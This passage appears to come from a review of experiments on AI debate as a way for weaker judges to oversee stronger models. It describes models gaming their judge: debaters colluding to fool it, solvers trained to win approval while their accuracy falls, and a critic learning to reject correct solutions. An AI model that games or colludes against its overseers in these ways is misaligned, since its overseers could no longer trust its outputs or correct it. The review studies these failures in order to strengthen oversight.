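An AI judge must also be trustworthy. Wells and colleagues assume that developers have ensured this, for example by training the judge to match human verdicts on a small collection of debates. They now think AI companies may want their most capable model as the judge, provided it seems no less aligned than older ones. The judge and the debaters could then be the same model. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters are trying to win, since debaters that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They suggest starting debate training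 before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

The judge may also share the debaters' mistakes. Language models learn from much the same text, and in experiments the judge is often a smaller model from the debaters' family. If all of them have learned the same falsehood, neither the opposing debater nor the judge has reason to question it.

### Hidden stories and visible problems

Many early experiments with AI judges used stories that only the debaters could read. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to debate in this setting. Their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier studies. Without fine-tuning, it sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time.

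Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, even though their reward depended only on the judge's confidence. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no similar gain. However, most of debate's advantage over a single consultant disappeared when the judge read arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without replying to each other. Much of the benefit apparently came from hearing both sides, and less from the rebuttals.

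A hidden story also makes the judge's job easier in one way, because a genuine quotation gives the judge a new fact. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts and needs help with the reasoning. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic in 2024, letting the judge see the whole problem, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate could even do worse on such tasks than letting the judge answer alone.

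### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate helps in this harder setting in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge then ruled on the solution. For comparison, the judge also ruled after reading only the solution, and after reading the solution with the solver's defence but no critic. In that last case the solver acted as a consultant who had chosen its own answer, so it never had to defend one it thought was wrong.

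A June update by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge*, added mathematics. Both versions score the judge by macro-F1, the average of its scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. This penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
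|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
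| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight pairings, but it was well ahead of the solution alone in only four. In the gpt-oss pairing on mathematics, the solver's defence made the judge perform worse, and adding a critic only reversed that decline. So part of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the harm a one-sided defence can do, even when the consultant is sincere.

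One reader of the update suspected that macro-F1 overstated the benefit of debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often. The researchers then reported plain accuracy, which was between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points higher with debate in those five pairings. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the programming gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points of macro-F1 to about 7.

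In the three pairings that improved with debate in the May experiments, the gain came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work. A single criticism was enough, because later rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts.

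Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Debaters found solutions easier to check than to produce in every pairing, including those where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough. In both pairings that failed in May, the critic was no better at checking than the judge. Those judges also did their own checks less often when they had a critic to read. In a review of correct verdicts by gpt-oss, the model had done its own check of the solution in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

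Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiments can't show whether either would be enough alone.

Their critic was also free to agree with the solver. The same reader objected that this was "just a scaffolded grader" and didn't test adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that their version wasn't adversarial. Their results show that a second opinion can improve a judge's verdicts, but one from a critic arguing only to win might be less reliable.

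### Mistakes that the judge inherits

A judge that gains from a better critic may also adopt the critic's mistakes. In the three pairings where the judge improved in May, its score after debate was within three points of the critic's. The June update measured how well judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong.

| Debaters and judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
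|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Recall is the share of solutions of a given kind that the judge labels correctly. The researchers suspect that their judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check the solution and treat both sides critically. This seems to conflict with the May finding that successful judges nearly always did their own checks. But that review covered only correct verdicts, so it can't show how often a judge checked when the critic misled it.

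Other explanations are possible. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, and the judge would probably do worse on those even without a critic. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models in every pairing, so they may have had the same blind spots. A test could compare these verdicts with the same judge's verdicts on the same questions without a critic, then repeat the comparison with a critic from another family. The researchers said they would run tests across families.

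### Letting the experts agree

Jiang and colleagues tried to spare the judge most of its work. In their method, disagreement resolution, two expert models look for the "crux" of their disagreement, the premise or step on which it depends. After each round, either expert may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one expert had the right answer and the other had a wrong one. On average, the weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after two experts argued separately without seeing each other's case, and 49.2% after a debate in which neither expert could change sides. Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so debate gave these judges essentially no help.

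A simple calculation shows when agreement should help. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right answer from two that remain in dispute. If the judge accepts any answer that the experts agree on, its accuracy is about

P(experts agree on the right answer) + q × P(experts still disagree)

In debate the experts always disagree, so accuracy equals *q*, the probability that the judge picks the right side. A judge who guesses has *q* = 1/2 and does better with disagreement resolution whenever the experts agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. A judge who picks the right side 80% of the time would gain only if the experts were right more than 80% of the time when they agreed.

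This matches what Jiang and colleagues found when they compared judges of different ability. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. The comparison covers only one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judges barely differed in ability on the other pair's questions.

The judge contributes very little here. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. If the experts agree on a wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly accept it. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 led both weak judges to the right answer less than 39% of the time, so the experts must have talked each other out of right answers more often than wrong ones. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%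 overall, slightly more than disagreement resolution did.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. They think dishonest experts would defeat their method and debate equally. But in a debate the opponent at least gains by exposing a lie, and their method removes that incentive. Their method suits a weak judge with honest advisers, whereas debate is meant for advisers who may be dishonest.

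### Rewarding a solver with the judge's verdicts

Of these experiments, only Arnesen and colleagues' trained the debaters. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash series on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. They compared debate with ordinary AI feedback, where the judge reads the solution without a critic, and with a reward based on the true answers.

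At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems after training with debate, 72.6% after ordinary feedback and 77.3% after training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on the weaker judge's verdicts instead of the true answers.

With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than with ordinary feedback, which matters more than the two-point gain. Developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so with ordinary feedback they don't know when to stop.

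They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. Its verdicts stayed reliable longest when the solver could answer the critic, less long with a critic but no rebuttal, and least long with no critic. A model trained by the weakened judge with rebuttals was nearly as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with a critic. The normal judge gained nothing from rebuttals, which agrees with the result for prompted models when the judge is fairly capable. But the weakened judge's results suggest that letting the solver reply can partly make up for a weak judge in training.

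Learning to please the judge also seems to generalize better than learning mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, training with rewards based on true answers generalized much less well to new problems, while training with rewards from the judge generalized nearly as well as before. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas each problem requires different mathematics. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool might therefore teach a model to fool it on many others.

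The judge also limited what an honest critic could achieve. In a separate experiment, a critic trained on the true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

### Worse verdicts and better solutions

Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, and the judging got worse. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters served as both solver and critic, and the judge was either a Llama model with 8 billion parameters or the same Qwen model. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call correct solutions wrong, and the Llama judge increasingly rejected them. The Qwen judge did too, but more slowly and less severely.

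Even so, the solver kept improving. With the weaker judge, it did better under debate than when it argued alone, but worse than when the reward came from the true answers. Each setting was run only once, so chance may have affected these comparisons.

A solver can learn from such poor verdicts because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that earned more reward than the average. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but the solver still earns more on average by being right. A judge that accepts 98% of both kinds would be more accurate if most solutions were right, but the solver would learn nothing from it. For training, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions matters more than its overall accuracy.

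Wells and colleagues trace the problem to two rules. Their critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and it always had the last word. Penalising false criticism or having both sides give their final statements at once might help, but the researchers don't know whether these changes would fix the problem or just produce a subtler one.

Kenton and colleagues' critic also defeated the judge until they limited the length of its output. The studies also differ in that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve nearly all of its problems before training, so they had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think this may partly explain why the two results differ.

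It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the safety research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by drawing 50 solutions from a model and 50 criticisms of each, then calculating what would happen if a debater took up to 20 of these at random and used the one that did best with the judge. On programming problems without a critic, solutions selected this way won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the criticisms in the same way brought no further detectable improvement across the 28 questions.

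In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, by contrast, a critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained was no better than no critic. The methods may explain the difference. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks the model already tries now and then, whereas training can gradually teach it tricks it would almost never have tried at first. A fixed critic may be good enough when solutions are only being selected, but fall behind as the solver learns new tricks in training. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that a trained critic may start to matter once the solver has learned to exploit a fixed one.

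### A capable judge or a small gap

A judge may fail during training because it is a poor judge or because the model being trained is too capable for it. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a handicapped judge can't separate these explanations, because weakening a judge also widens the capability gap between it and the model.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (October 2026), Wang tried to separate the two. Wang trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems against various judges, in 12 combinations. There was no opponent, and the judge was given a solution without the right answer and judged whether it was correct.

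The judges' approval rose without any clear improvement in the solutions. Under a judge with 3 billion parameters, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but did not detectably help the smaller one, so the judge was not the smaller model's only obstacle.

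Wang measured how far each judge moved from its starting error rate towards accepting every wrong solution. With the smaller model, the figure was 98% for the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 82% for the 3-billion judge and 37% for the 7-billion judge. Size predicted the figure poorly across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended at 37%, 67% and 85%. How reliably a judge rated right solutions above wrong ones before training was a better predictor. Its correlation with the final figure was −0.69, so more reliable judges tended to be fooled less.

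The gap between the judge and the model explained less. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was judging should have lasted longer because of that lead, but the model fooled it about three and a half times sooner. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved problems about as well as the model, so these results give little evidence about clearly weaker judges, which are the ones debate is meant for.

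Wang also tested whether different judges accept the same mistakes. Wrong solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge that was not used in the training. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges moved the Llama judge between 7% and 36% of the way towards accepting everything, although these figures include some correct solutions that the marking software had misread. A second judge from another model family should therefore catch many of the mistakes that a weak judge misses, but perhaps fewer of those that a strong judge misses.

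### Prover-estimator debate in practice

In theory, prover-estimator debate should work better than having one critic attack a solution. Guan and Hou tried to train models to debate this way on questions about long stories, using stronger models to check the final claims. The theory depends on several assumptions, and they list how each one failed.

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
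|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities become accurate | His errors fluctuated without steady improvement |
| Alice's arguments are stable, so small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion | Her subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support |
| Each player learns a best reply to the other | Alice's play hardly changed, and her average reward stayed negative or near zero |
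| The final check is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to the truth |

The failures made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims were hard to check, so the checks were noisy, Bob learned little from them, and Alice got no useful reward for finding his mistakes. The second failure is also more basic than the stability problem in the theory. Subclaims that have little to do with the main claim can't support it at all, so there is no argument to be stable or unstable.

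Guan and Hou call these failures structural, not just a matter of scale, but their evidence is thin. Most of the experiments used a model with one billion parameters, the debates were short, and training lasted at most 100 rounds, with Alice's model changing only once every five rounds. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn, but the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. The players never became good enough to test whether Bob could resist an obfuscated argument.

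The experiment does show that a reliable final check is hard to provide even when the checker is much stronger than the debaters. Bob also had more help than he gets in the theory, because Guan and Hou trained him directly on the checkers' answers.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their tasks. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which it fails, and a critic of a visual puzzle can point to a square that breaks the proposed rule. The judge can confirm either with little knowledge. Jiang and colleagues' questions often depended on expert knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, and a weak judge has no similar way to check a claim about a chemical reaction. Mathematics is somewhere in between. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to rule on the final answer, so even after the critic found a real flaw in the reasoning,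 it might still have to work out whether the answer was right.

Debate is also more likely to succeed when information is hidden from the judge, because a debater who has read the story nearly always has something useful to tell a judge who hasn't. When everyone can see the problem, the debaters can help only if they understand it better than the judge does, which wasn't true of some of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested.

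Experiments with prompted and trained debaters measure different things. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on debaters that had never practised against the judge, so the gains they found might not hold once debaters are trained. Wells and colleagues found that verdicts can get worse even as solutions improve. A developer who tested only the judge's accuracy could therefore reject a protocol that trains a good solver, or adopt one that stops working once the debaters learn the judge's weaknesses.

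Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure judge hacking. For open-ended work, Kenton and colleagues suggest comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of the training. This would reveal many of the weaker judge's mistakes, but not those that both judges make.
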